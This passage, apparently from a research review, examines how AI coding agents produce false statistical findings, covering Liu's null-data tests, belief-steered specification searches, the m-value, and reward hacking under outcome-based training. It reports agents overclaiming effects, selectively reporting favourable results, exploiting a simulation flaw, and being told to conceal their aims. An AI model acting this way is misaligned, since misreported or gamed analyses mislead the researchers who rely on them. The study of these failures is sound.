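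This comparison doesn't show that the agents are no better than a regression in general. Terra's interval on the second method runs from 2 points behind the test to 24 points ahead, so Terra could still have a useful advantage. The comparison also favored the conventional test, which looks for exactly the kind of relationship that Liu planted, a straight-line link with one of the supplied series. It didn't measure whether the agents are better at finding more complicated patterns.

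Liu also calculated how well a forecaster would do by using the agent's model after a positive conclusion and the historical average otherwise. With the strongest signal, forecasts based on the commercial agents' conclusions explained 0.16% to 0.17% more of the variation in later returns than the historical average did. The same strategy based on the conventional test gained 0.23%. On null data, all four agents made the forecasts worse than the historical average.

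### The standard of evidence the agents chose

Liu's instructions asked for a winning model, allowed the agent to conclude that there was none, and set no significance level. An agent that reported success on a third of the null datasets therefore broke no rule. Liu correctly interprets the rates as the agents' implicit standard of evidence, since nobody had asked them to follow the 5% convention that a scientist accepts when testing one planned hypothesis at that level.

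A lenient standard of evidence might be sensible here. An agent that expected most datasets to contain a signal would lose little by claiming success on thin evidence, and 240 of the 350 datasets did contain one. However, the agents overrated their forecasts, Qwen most of all. When Qwen predicted success, it put the probability at 54% on average, but its forecasts won only 8% of the time. The agents were therefore too optimistic by their own stated probabilities, whether or not 5% is the right threshold.

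The bias was also only partial. On null data, the commercial agents declined to claim success 56% to 84% of the time, and Opus stopped on 32 of the 110 datasets, concluding that there was nothing to predict. An agent that cared only about positive findings would have claimed one every time, since the task did not penalize this. The rates alone can't show which of the four explanations (a learned proxy, imitation, compliance or error) accounts for the claims the agents did make.

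### One sentence about significance

The 5% rule nearly ended the agents' false claims. It was a single added sentence that required them to reject the hypothesis of "no out-of-sample predictability", after allowing for their own searches, before predicting success. Liu ran the three commercial agents with this sentence on the 110 null datasets and the 80 with the strongest signal. For Opus, the original runs served as the control. OpenAI can change the models behind the names Sol and Terra without notice, so Liu also reran those two without the sentence, interleaved with the runs that included it. In these control reruns, the false-claim rates on null data were 20% for Sol and 41% for Terra, close to the original 16% and 44%.

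| | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Detection without it | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Across the three agents, the sentence changed 100 conclusions on null data from positive to negative and none from negative to positive. Every null run ended in a verdict, so agents giving up doesn't explain the drop in positive conclusions. Oddly, the agents also stopped less often to declare that there was nothing to predict. Opus did so in 3 null datasets instead of 32, and Sol in none instead of 25. With the sentence, they mostly submitted a model and predicted that it would lose.

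Prompting reduced false positives, which was mostly a success for Opus, but Sol and Terra became too strict. Opus found 45% of the strongest signals, compared with about 39% for a conventional test as strict as Opus had become. Sol found 6% and Terra 15%, while a test with a 1% false-positive rate finds about 25%. Liu's experiment doesn't identify the cause. The two models may have penalised themselves too heavily for their own searches, or they may have taken "out-of-sample" literally and set aside part of the 700 months for testing, which leaves less data for detecting a weak signal. In either case, a user who saw only their clean record on null data would not notice that they had become too strict.

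Liu also did not establish that the sentence produces the 5% rate it specifies. Opus's interval extends to 8%, so its true rate could be above 5%.

### What the false positives do to a thousand hypotheses

Suppose a research group gives an agent 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and the agent performs as it did in Liu's experiment. The figures below are calculated from his rates and assume that every true effect is as strong as the strongest signal in his experiment.

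| | True effects claimed (of 100) | False effects claimed (of 900) | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, no sentence | 74 | 306 | 19% |
| Opus 5.5, 5% sentence | 45 | 27 | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, no sentence | 59 | 180 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% sentence | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, no sentence | 71 | 369 | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, 5% sentence | 15 | 9 | 63% |
| Conventional test | 56 | 72 | 44% |

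Without the sentence, Opus finds nearly three quarters of the true effects, but about four in five of its claims are false. With the sentence, most of its claims are true, but it misses more than half of the true effects.

The figures with the sentence are fragile because they depend on very small false-positive rates. If Opus's real rate were 8%, the top of Liu's interval, it would make 72 false claims and only 38% of its claims would be true. Sol made no false claims in 110 datasets, but that is compatible with a real rate of 3%. At that rate it would make 27 false claims and 6 true ones, so 18% of its claims would be true, a smaller share than without the sentence.

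For Opus, adding the sentence loses 29 true findings and avoids 279 false ones, so leaving it out makes sense only if the benefit of a true finding is more than about ten times the harm of a false one. A group screening inexpensive leads for a later experiment might accept that tradeoff, but a group that publishes whatever the agent claims should not.

Liu suggests instead that the agent search and submit a forecast, and that the researcher apply a fixed rule to data the agent has never seen. When he tried this on the commercial agents' forecasts, the rule gave positive results on no more than 5% of null datasets, but it detected only 25% to 28% of the strongest signals. When Liu gave the agents the sentence, Opus detected more of these signals than the rule did, while Sol and Terra detected fewer.

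Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, built a fuller version for agents that look for investment factors, the characteristics that are supposed to predict which shares will do well. The agent proposes factors, and a fixed statistical procedure that it can't alter scores them on market outcomes revealed only after submission. They tested this procedure in a synthetic world where they knew which factors were real, using a simple script to propose factors. Three deliberately flawed procedures accepted 5 to 11 times as many substandard factors. Replacing the script with a language model did not close the gap. The flawed procedures were not agents judging their own work, so the result bears on Liu's proposal only indirectly, but it suggests that the choice of judge matters more for false findings than the choice of searcher.

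### A sentence about earlier research, and a flaw in the data

Liu gave each agent the same 160 datasets, some null and some with a signal, along with an optimistic sentence about earlier research, a sceptical one, or neither. Sol predicted success on 19% of datasets after the sceptical sentence, 38% after the neutral instructions and 59% after the optimistic sentence. Terra's rates were 34%, 68% and 87%. Opus, whose neutral rate was 46%, shifted less than either. The optimistic sentence also raised claims of success on the null datasets. Miao and colleagues found that personas had a similar effect, leading agents to opposing conclusions from the same data.

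These 160 datasets had a flaw. Liu had built their random shocks by drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of residuals from a real financial series, so stretches of returns recurred. Some of Terra's models used this repetition, matching recent months to an earlier stretch and predicting whatever had followed it. This also worked on the held-out months because the same stretches appeared there.

Of everything in Liu's study, these models come closest to reward hacking that exploits a flaw in the environment, because they scored well through an accident of the simulation and would be useless on a real market. But Liu had asked for a model that beat the average, the repeats really were in the data, and Terra could not know whether they were a bug or a real finding. Held-out data does not protect against this problem, because a fresh sample from a flawed source will have the same flaw.

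The exploit also complicates the wording experiment, because it appeared in 17 of Terra's runs after the optimistic sentence and only 5 after the sceptical one. Liu recalculated the results in the way least favourable to his own finding, counting every exploiting run as a failure under the optimistic sentence and as a success under the sceptical one. This reduced Terra's gap between the two sentences from 53 percentage points to 42. He took his main error rates from the other datasets, whose shocks don't repeat.

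The same agent also sometimes reached different verdicts on the same data. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the main datasets, half of them null. Two runs on the same dataset disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. A user who doesn't like an answer can therefore rerun the agent and will sometimes get the other verdict. Reporting only the final run would be p-hacking by the user, even if the agent analyzed the data honestly every time.

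### Other tests on shuffled and simulated data

The same models behave very differently when the request changes. *Inference after coding agents* reports a simulation with no true effects in which four agents had to produce one compelling, defensible finding. They reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, with Opus 5.5 the lowest and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. In Liu's experiment Sol was the more cautious of the two, with a false-positive rate of 16% against 34% for Opus. The studies measure different things, since the first counts p-values of 0.05 or less and Liu's counts predictions about future forecasts. The reversal is still a reason to doubt that a model has a single false-positive rate across tasks. A request for a compelling finding also presupposes that one exists, so reporting none looks like failing the task.

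Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran GPT-5.2-Codex, an older coding agent, on eleven published datasets that come with yes-or-no questions. They shuffled every column separately to destroy all relationships between columns, then ran the agent 100 times per dataset. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and sometimes it still concluded that a strong relationship existed. The researchers read those analyses and found that in some the agent misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value.

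Only the second fault is p-hacking. The first is the kind of statistical error that would occur even without a bias towards positive findings. The researchers then asked a second agent to estimate how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. On the shuffled data, where a reader would most need these estimates, they were nearly uninformative. Their correlation with the actual frequencies was 0.18, compared with 0.34 on the real data.

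This kind of error occurs even when the agent has only one hypothesis to test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) describes a cancer dataset in which a few extreme values create an apparent link between the number of mutations and the purity of a tumour sample. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a significant link. A rank-based test, which extreme values barely affect, shows no significant link. On the harder half of the paper's 425 tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the correct verdict on significance 58% of the time. That score counts both false positives and missed effects, so it is evidence of weak statistics but doesn't show whether the model favours positive results.

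Earlier agents were often much more conservative. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) introduced *POPPER*, a method that tests a hypothesis through a series of smaller predictions and combines the evidence in a way that stays valid whenever testing stops. The agent that designs each test sees only the names and descriptions of the columns, so it can't pick a test after looking at the values. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns and set the permitted error rate at 10%.

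They also ran four general-purpose agents without these safeguards, most of them using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These agents made false claims between 8% and 25% of the time on hypotheses from published studies in six fields, and between 0% and 10% of the time on two sets of hypotheses about genes. One agent made no false claims about genes because, like Sol with the 5% sentence, it made hardly any claims. It confirmed only 1% of the true hypotheses in one set and 2% in the other. POPPER's false-positive rate stayed between 8% and 10% on all three collections, and it confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. But its results depended on the model it used. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, its false-positive rate was 23% on the published hypotheses and 78% on one of the gene sets.

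The tendency to report an effect where none exists may not be specific to statistics. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) describes tests in which language models looked for the rule behind series of numbers. Models, including reasoning models, often asserted a pattern in random series. OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave a pattern that it had already recognised as wrong. The tests involved no p-values, so a learned preference for significant results can't explain these answers. A general reluctance to report finding nothing could explain both them and significance-seeking.

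### Kucharski's trial of Claude Code

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes an informal trial in which he simulated data on 100 people, with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours that were all random noise. He gave the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019) and included a graph.

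He then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many things the agent had compared. It replied that it had run about 25 tests, that the corrected p-value was 0.475, and that no result remained significant after correction. It also admitted that it had compared the two most extreme education groups after seeing the pattern. The agent could do the correction but had left it out of its first report.

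A fresh session on the same file produced three new findings and explained why each mattered. One was that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). This result is surprising because 25 independent tests on noise should produce a p-value that small in only about one in 400 datasets, and because the first session, which had compared groups across the same file, named p = 0.019 as its strongest result. Either the first session skipped this comparison, one of the sessions made a calculation error, or the simulated columns were not quite independent. Another finding was that more screen time went with fewer steps among the young and more steps among the over-70s. The agent gave correlations of −0.26 and +0.17 but no p-values. If the 100 people were divided evenly among its four age groups, neither correlation would be close to significant.

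Two sessions on one dataset can't show how often this happens, and the request for interesting patterns invited the agent to find some. The agent may have retracted its finding because Kucharski's question reminded it of a statistical problem, or because the question signalled that he doubted the answer. Asking the same question about a file with a strong, real pattern would help to distinguish these explanations, because a careful analyst would correct for the 25 tests and keep the finding.

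## How agents choose which analyses to try and which to report

A false-positive rate does not show how an agent reached its result. The agent can steer the result during the search, by fitting more specifications of the kind that give the answer it favours, or at the end, by choosing a favourable result from those it already has. To tell the two apart, researchers need the discarded specifications as well as the reported one, and Miao and colleagues kept them.

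### Ten rounds of ten specifications

One of their four experiments examined how immigration affects public support for welfare. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which questioned about 152,000 people in 46 countries between 1985 and 2016. An analyst can choose among six questions about welfare, such as whether the government should provide jobs or health care, and several measures of immigration. Some measure the stock of immigrants (the foreign-born share of the population) and others the flow (recent net migration). The other three experiments examined whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

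Each agent was a copy of Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6, and its instructions began with a paragraph describing its beliefs. In the immigration experiment, half the agents played a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other half played a scientist who wanted looser laws and thought that it does not. Agents in the coffee experiment also disagreed about the direction of the effect. In the remaining two experiments, believers thought that an effect existed and sceptics doubted it. Each experiment had 20 agents per belief, for a total of 160 runs. Every prompt asked for a rigorous analysis without requesting a particular result.

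Each run then had the same steps:

1. The agent fitted ten specifications and saved the results.
2. It reviewed them, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more. It did this until it had completed ten rounds, always with the full record of earlier rounds in view.
3. It shortlisted ten of the hundred specifications and chose one of them as its headline finding.
4. A second agent checked the chosen analysis and repaired faulty statistics, and a third agent, running another company's model, passed or failed it.

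Before every round, the instructions told the agent to "recall your perspective on this research question". They also required exactly one headline estimate, so an agent could not report that its hundred specifications gave conflicting estimates.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly the same average estimates on all four questions. The averages moved steadily apart over the next nine rounds, and Miao and colleagues count this divergence as the effect of exploration. The estimates the agents finally reported were even further apart than the tenth-round averages, and they count this extra distance as the effect of selection. Both effects contributed substantially to the final gap on every question.

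### How the search drifted

The immigration experiment shows how exploration can favour a belief without any single bad choice. The stock and the flow of immigrants are both defensible measures of immigration. Specifications that used the stock mostly gave negative estimates, meaning that more immigration went with less support for welfare, while those that used the flow tended to give positive ones. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock measure. Across all the analytical choices that Miao and colleagues recorded, pro-immigration agents tended to favour those with more positive results on average (a rank correlation of 0.72).

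The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran almost the same simple regression on data pooled from all countries and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to add fixed effects, which absorb stable differences between countries. Its objection was reasonable, since countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways. But the objection applied equally to both regressions, and only the agent with an unwelcome result raised it.

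Over the whole set of specifications, the remedy of adding country fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so the agent probably did not know which choice would help it. It examined an unwelcome result more critically than a welcome one and kept searching. This is enough to make a search behave like optimisation, because each round depends on how the agent judged the last. These agents had no score to define a good result, so they had to judge results themselves, knowing which belief they had been assigned.

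By the end, the average effects reported by the opposing immigration agents differed by 0.020. This means that the reported change in the probability of supporting welfare, for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, differed by two percentage points between the two sides. In an earlier project, 42 human research teams with stated views on immigration had analysed the same survey, and the gap between the two camps was 0.028. The agents reproduced 72% of that human gap.

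The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 in their average Z statistic (which, like a t-statistic, is significant beyond about 2), compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Since the agents' estimates were closer together than the humans', the agents' standard errors must generally have been much smaller. A reader would therefore have seen two confident reports that contradicted each other.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration measures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap fell to 0.008, but chance alone would almost never produce one that large, so it must come from the agents' choices. It is not a false-positive rate of the kind Liu measured, because the agents had to report an estimate whether or not they believed it.

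On social media and gut bacteria, sceptical agents reported smaller effects than believers did. An agent p-hacking only for significance would have reported large effects under either belief. These agents moved towards the conclusion the prompt favoured, even when that was a small effect. This fits compliance with the request better than a fixed preference for positive findings. The agents could still have a weaker general preference for positive findings, because comparing believers with sceptics would not reveal a bias both groups shared.

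### Why reviewers passed most of the reports

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and passed the two sides of each question at similar rates. The gaps above include only reports that passed. To check the AI reviewer, Miao and colleagues gave 40 of the reports to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three per report, without telling them that an AI had produced the analyses. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports, or 78%.

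The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and individually they passed only 69% of the reports. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports. This is only modest validation, because when most reports pass, two reviewers judging at random would agree on well over half. The overall pass rates are more trustworthy than the verdict on any one report.

Neither kind of reviewer could have caught the selection, because they received a description of only the chosen specification, including its outcome, sample, controls and model, and did not see the other 99. Their instructions were to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an analysis is reasonable, but they cannot tell whether the agent chose it from a hundred reasonable analyses because of its result.

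### A verdict that changed while the estimates did not

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes an experiment, using the same survey, in which assigned beliefs made almost no difference. The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each. Each run tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agent wrote a plan, ran the analysis and wrote a conclusion, which the researchers classified as supporting the hypothesis or not.

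With no added instruction, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3. Of the 72 human teams that had worked on the same question, 8 supported it. So neither agent leaned towards a positive finding. However, both could search the web, and a published study had already reported no effect, which could have influenced their conclusions.

The researchers next opened the prompt by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it therefore supported tougher immigration laws. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the assigned belief. Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4. With 20 runs per condition, these changes could easily be due to chance, and a moderate real effect could go undetected.

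The belief did change how the agents worked. Claude Code included more countries, while Codex added fixed effects and other terms to its models. Neither agent made the choices that had led anti-immigration human researchers to more negative estimates. In a few plans, the belief's influence is more explicit. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, quotes a plan in which the agent wrote, "I expect the hypothesis to receive support", and proposed a test better able to detect an effect. In another run, Claude Code set an easier rule for declaring support than it had used without the belief. Its usual rule required significant results on four of the six welfare questions individually, but the new one required a significant result only on the combined scale, with four questions pointing the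 same way. It then declared support at p = 0.050 exactly.

A different instruction had a large effect on one agent. The researchers asked it for "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Added instruction | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
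| A belief that the hypothesis is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little. On average, 26.0% of the estimates in a run were negative and significant, up from 18.7%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Most of its regressions still showed no significant effect, but nearly all of its conclusions now supported the hypothesis.

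The researchers' explanation is that Claude Code committed less often to a rule for reaching a verdict, such as "support if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". Eleven plans written without the new instruction contained an explicit rule, compared with eight written with it. Among the runs without a rule, at least ten of twelve supported the hypothesis under the new instruction, compared with two of nine without it.

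Missing rules can't be the main reason, though. Of the 20 runs with the instruction, 18 supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight that wrote a rule must have supported it too. Without the instruction, none of the eleven runs with a rule did. With it, only two conclusions quoted a rule the agent had set in advance, down from ten, and in three runs the agent loosened its criterion.

A simpler reading is that the instruction asked Claude Code to select among its results, and it did. The researchers averaged over every model that a run fitted, so choosing which models to report does not change the average. An agent that fits fifty models and writes up the three most favourable has the same average as one that fits the same fifty and reports them all fairly. The unchanged estimates are therefore compatible with strong steering at the reporting step, where Miao and colleagues also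 found a widening gap. Codex mostly did not comply with the same instruction, so the weakness is not common to all agents. The researchers caution against reading Claude Code's behaviour as intentional deception, and following an explicit request is weak evidence of that.

### Beliefs, instructions and the room to search

A much larger experiment separates believing a hypothesis from being told to find support for it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. They fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things.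 Estimates on the television question still ranged from negative to positive among analyses that passed an audit.

Each agent received one of five prompts. The first was neutral, the second expressed doubt about the hypothesis and the third expressed confidence in it. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the defensible specification that most supported the hypothesis, using one-sided tests and no correction for multiple testing. The fifth added that the agent's main objective was to maximise the evidence by whatever means, and told it not to mention this in the report. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was higher under the fifth prompt than under the doubtful one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Results under the doubtful and confident prompts differed only modestly, even though the confident prompt described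 the analysis as the last piece of evidence needed for a paper in a top journal.

The audit also differed from the review in Miao and colleagues' experiment. An AI auditor read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three prompts that did not ask for a search, and 53% and 57% under the two that did, where searching and overclaiming were far more common. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not eliminate the differences between prompts. Transcripts evidently help a reviewer detect these problems, although an agent that follows instructions to search exhaustively is probably easier to catch than one that drifts into searching on its own. The auditor was also the same model as one of the four analysts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may have shared its blind spots.

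Two of the three studies found that belief alone has little effect, and the third found a large effect. Their designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Miao and colleagues | *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent received the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder before every round | One opening sentence | A paragraph |
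| What the researchers compared | Two opposing beliefs | A belief and no belief | Doubt and confidence |
| How much the agent searched | 100 compulsory specifications, each round informed by the last | A plan first, then as many models as the agent chose | As much as the agent chose |
| What they measured | The one reported estimate | The average of all estimates, and the verdict | The verdict and the reported estimate |
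| Effect of belief alone | Large | None detected | Modest |

Comparing two opposing beliefs should give a bigger gap than comparing one belief with none, perhaps twice as big. This can't fully explain why the studies found different gaps, since Bertran and colleagues also compared opposing attitudes. The choice of agent doesn't explain it either, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they switched from Claude Code to Codex with GPT-5.4. Newer models may be harder to steer, as *Inference after coding agents* found, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are both newer than the models Miao and colleagues used.

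The compulsory search seems the most likely cause of the gap. A slight preference can greatly change what an agent reports when it must pick one of a hundred results, but even a strong belief gives it no such choice when it runs a single planned analysis. Miao and colleagues' prompts may have strengthened that preference by telling the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. A direct test would put the single opening sentence from *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* into the ten-round procedure, then remove the reminders to see how much of the gap they caused.

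### The m-value

A p-value holds the analysis fixed and describes how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value (short for multiverse value), which holds the data fixed and describes how unusual the analysis is. It compares a reported result with the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would give. If *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

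m = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

If 1.5% of the defensible analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, the m-value is 0.03. One human team's analysis in the immigration project had a Z statistic of −12.2, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was almost exactly 0.03 because about 3% of the agents' analyses were as extreme.

Nobody can list all the defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate their distribution with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes several researcher personas, in this case one for immigration, one against it and one neutral. Twenty agents with each persona complete the ten rounds, and the procedure keeps every specification instead of only the headline ones. This produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 had usable numbers and passed review. The reference distribution cost about $100 and can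 be reused for any claim about the same question and data.

Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative, and the middle 95% of the Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval from a single analysis was only 0.014 wide, so one analysis's interval greatly understates the uncertainty in this case.

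Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the human teams had reported. If those were typical draws from the same distribution, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues call this "consistent with substantial selective reporting".

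Other explanations fit at least as well. The agents' specifications had been repaired and reviewed, whereas the human ones were included if they had a finite Z statistic and came from a team with a stated view. Immigration varies only between countries and years, so a human analysis that treated 152,000 respondents as independent would have a standard error that is far too small and an enormous Z statistic, even without selection. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried. The 897 human specifications came from 42 teams, about 21 each, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

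The percentages support the same conclusion. They imply that about 34% of the human analyses were significant, compared with about 30% of the agents'. The human teams' significant results were more extreme, but not much more common. Somebody searching for significance could stop soon after Z passes 2, well inside the range from −5.3 to 2.9, so an excess of results beyond that range looks more like a difference in methods than like p-hacking.

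The m-value does little to prevent p-hacking. A researcher who wanted to show that immigration erodes support for welfare could report a Z statistic of −4, and one who wanted to show the opposite could report 2.5. Both results would be significant, with m-values above 0.05. If journals required a large m-value, an agent could search for the most favourable result that met the requirement. The reference distribution also reflects some of the steering it is meant to expose, because two of its three personas began with a strong belief. Their exploration probably widened the range and made extreme claims look more ordinary.

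An unusual analysis may also be the right one. If most analysts make the same mistake, the correct result will lie in the tail and receive a low m-value. Miao and colleagues present the m-value as measuring how typical a claim is, relative to a stated way of generating analyses, and acknowledge that it depends on the model, personas and prompts. When they rebuilt the reference with Codex and GPT-5.4, it agreed with the original on whether a human analysis fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This is reassuring about the choice of model, but less so about the procedure, which was the same both times.

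### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration prevents selection by making researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data. It protects much less when a language model produces the data or the analysis, because a researcher can run the model many times in private, find a prompt that gives the desired answer and only then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the analysis for a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher works out the procedure using current models, then publishes the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

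Thomas and colleagues tested language models that label data, the setting that Baumann and colleagues call LLM hacking, and not agents that search specifications. In one task, the model judged whether peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available to the public, so the correct share was presumably zero. In the other, the model read what a person had eaten on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer should be the second day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried eleven prompts and settings on each of 20 models. They counted a prompt as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

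A hack that worked on one model failed on the next model released 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% of the time for the food diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the study on 25 March 2026 and waiting for the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The thresholds were lenient, which makes the failure rates hard to interpret. With 100 pairs of days, a result needs to reach about 59% to be significant at the 5% level. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of trials, so it would appear to stop a hack in about 69% of cases, close to the observed 72.7%. Almost all the hacks that survived may have done so by chance. Some of the original hacks may also have been small random shifts that would have vanished on any second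 attempt. The protection was weaker, though still at least 50%, when Thomas and colleagues restricted the eligible models to a single provider.

The method would need changes to work for AI analysts. If the economist with the wage survey registers one exact regression, a newer model will run the same code on the same data and get the same p-value, which will still reflect any selection that went into choosing the regression. She would have to register the question, the prompt and the number of runs, and let the new agent choose the analysis. This would stop her from rewording the prompt or rerunning the agent until she got the result she wanted. It wouldn't stop the new agent from fitting a hundred specifications and reporting the one it preferred, or remove a tendency that successive models share. To control the agent's own selection, she would also need to register a rule for combining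 its results, or the kind of fixed test on unseen data that Liu suggests.

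## Whether training on outcomes teaches agents to seek positive results

Agents sometimes search through analyses and select among the results without being told to, and they may have learned to do this in training. Outcome-rewarded training scores only the final result of an attempt, so it can reinforce a lucky search as strongly as a sound analysis. Experiments in mathematics and programming support parts of this explanation, but no published study appears to have run the decisive experiment for statistics, which is to train a language model with significance as the reward.

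### How scoring only the result shapes behaviour

Suppose a developer gives a model a mathematics problem whose answer is 48, and the model makes eight attempts. Three end in 48, four end in other numbers, and one ends with "this cannot be determined". A checking program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in 48 and 0 to the rest, so the average score is 0.375. Training then adjusts the model according to the difference between each attempt's score and the average, which is +0.625 for the three correct attempts and −0.375 for the other five. The model becomes more likely to produce attempts like the three correct ones and less likely to produce attempts like the other five.

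The refusal counts as −0.375, the same as each of the four wrong answers. If one of the three correct attempts was a guess that the model checked by working backwards, it counts as +0.625, the same as a full derivation. Guessing is therefore a better strategy than refusing, as it is under the exam grading that Kalai and colleagues examined.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with reward for a correct final label in the right format. Late in training, its responses grew very long and its score dropped sharply. The model then stopped writing out its reasoning. Its output shrank to nine tokens (fragments of text), just enough for the label and the formatting, and its score recovered. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. The case is mild, because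 the model chose about as well without the reasoning. An AI analyst that learned to do the same would tell its user whether the training course worked without running a regression.

### When every training question has an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this kind of reward affects models' willingness to say "I don't know". They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but that reply was never rewarded. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, which were either competition problems with a key fact removed or a condition that made no sense, or factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases.

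In a second version, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable competition problems, ordinary training | The same, with 10% unanswerable problems in training | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | The same, with 10% unanswerable problems in training |
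|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

This is strong evidence because the two versions differ only in the mix of problems. Although the models practised only on mathematics, they also began to refuse unanswerable factual questions. Training barely changed the smallest model's behaviour on mathematics. The other three lost up to five percentage points of accuracy on four tests of answerable problems, and between three and eight on a fifth test with only 40 problems. Some of the loss may come from faulty training problems. A language model wrote the unanswerable ones, and two of the researchers found faults in about 13% of a sample.

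"I don't know" is a refusal, but "the course made no difference" is an answer that a checker with an answer key could reward. That answer can be correct only if some training datasets contain no real effect. The table below shows the reward an analyst would receive at 1 per correct verdict. The planned test and the twenty-test search perform as they did in the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

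| Training datasets with no effect | Claims an effect without looking | Runs one planned test | Reports the best of twenty tests | Never claims an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
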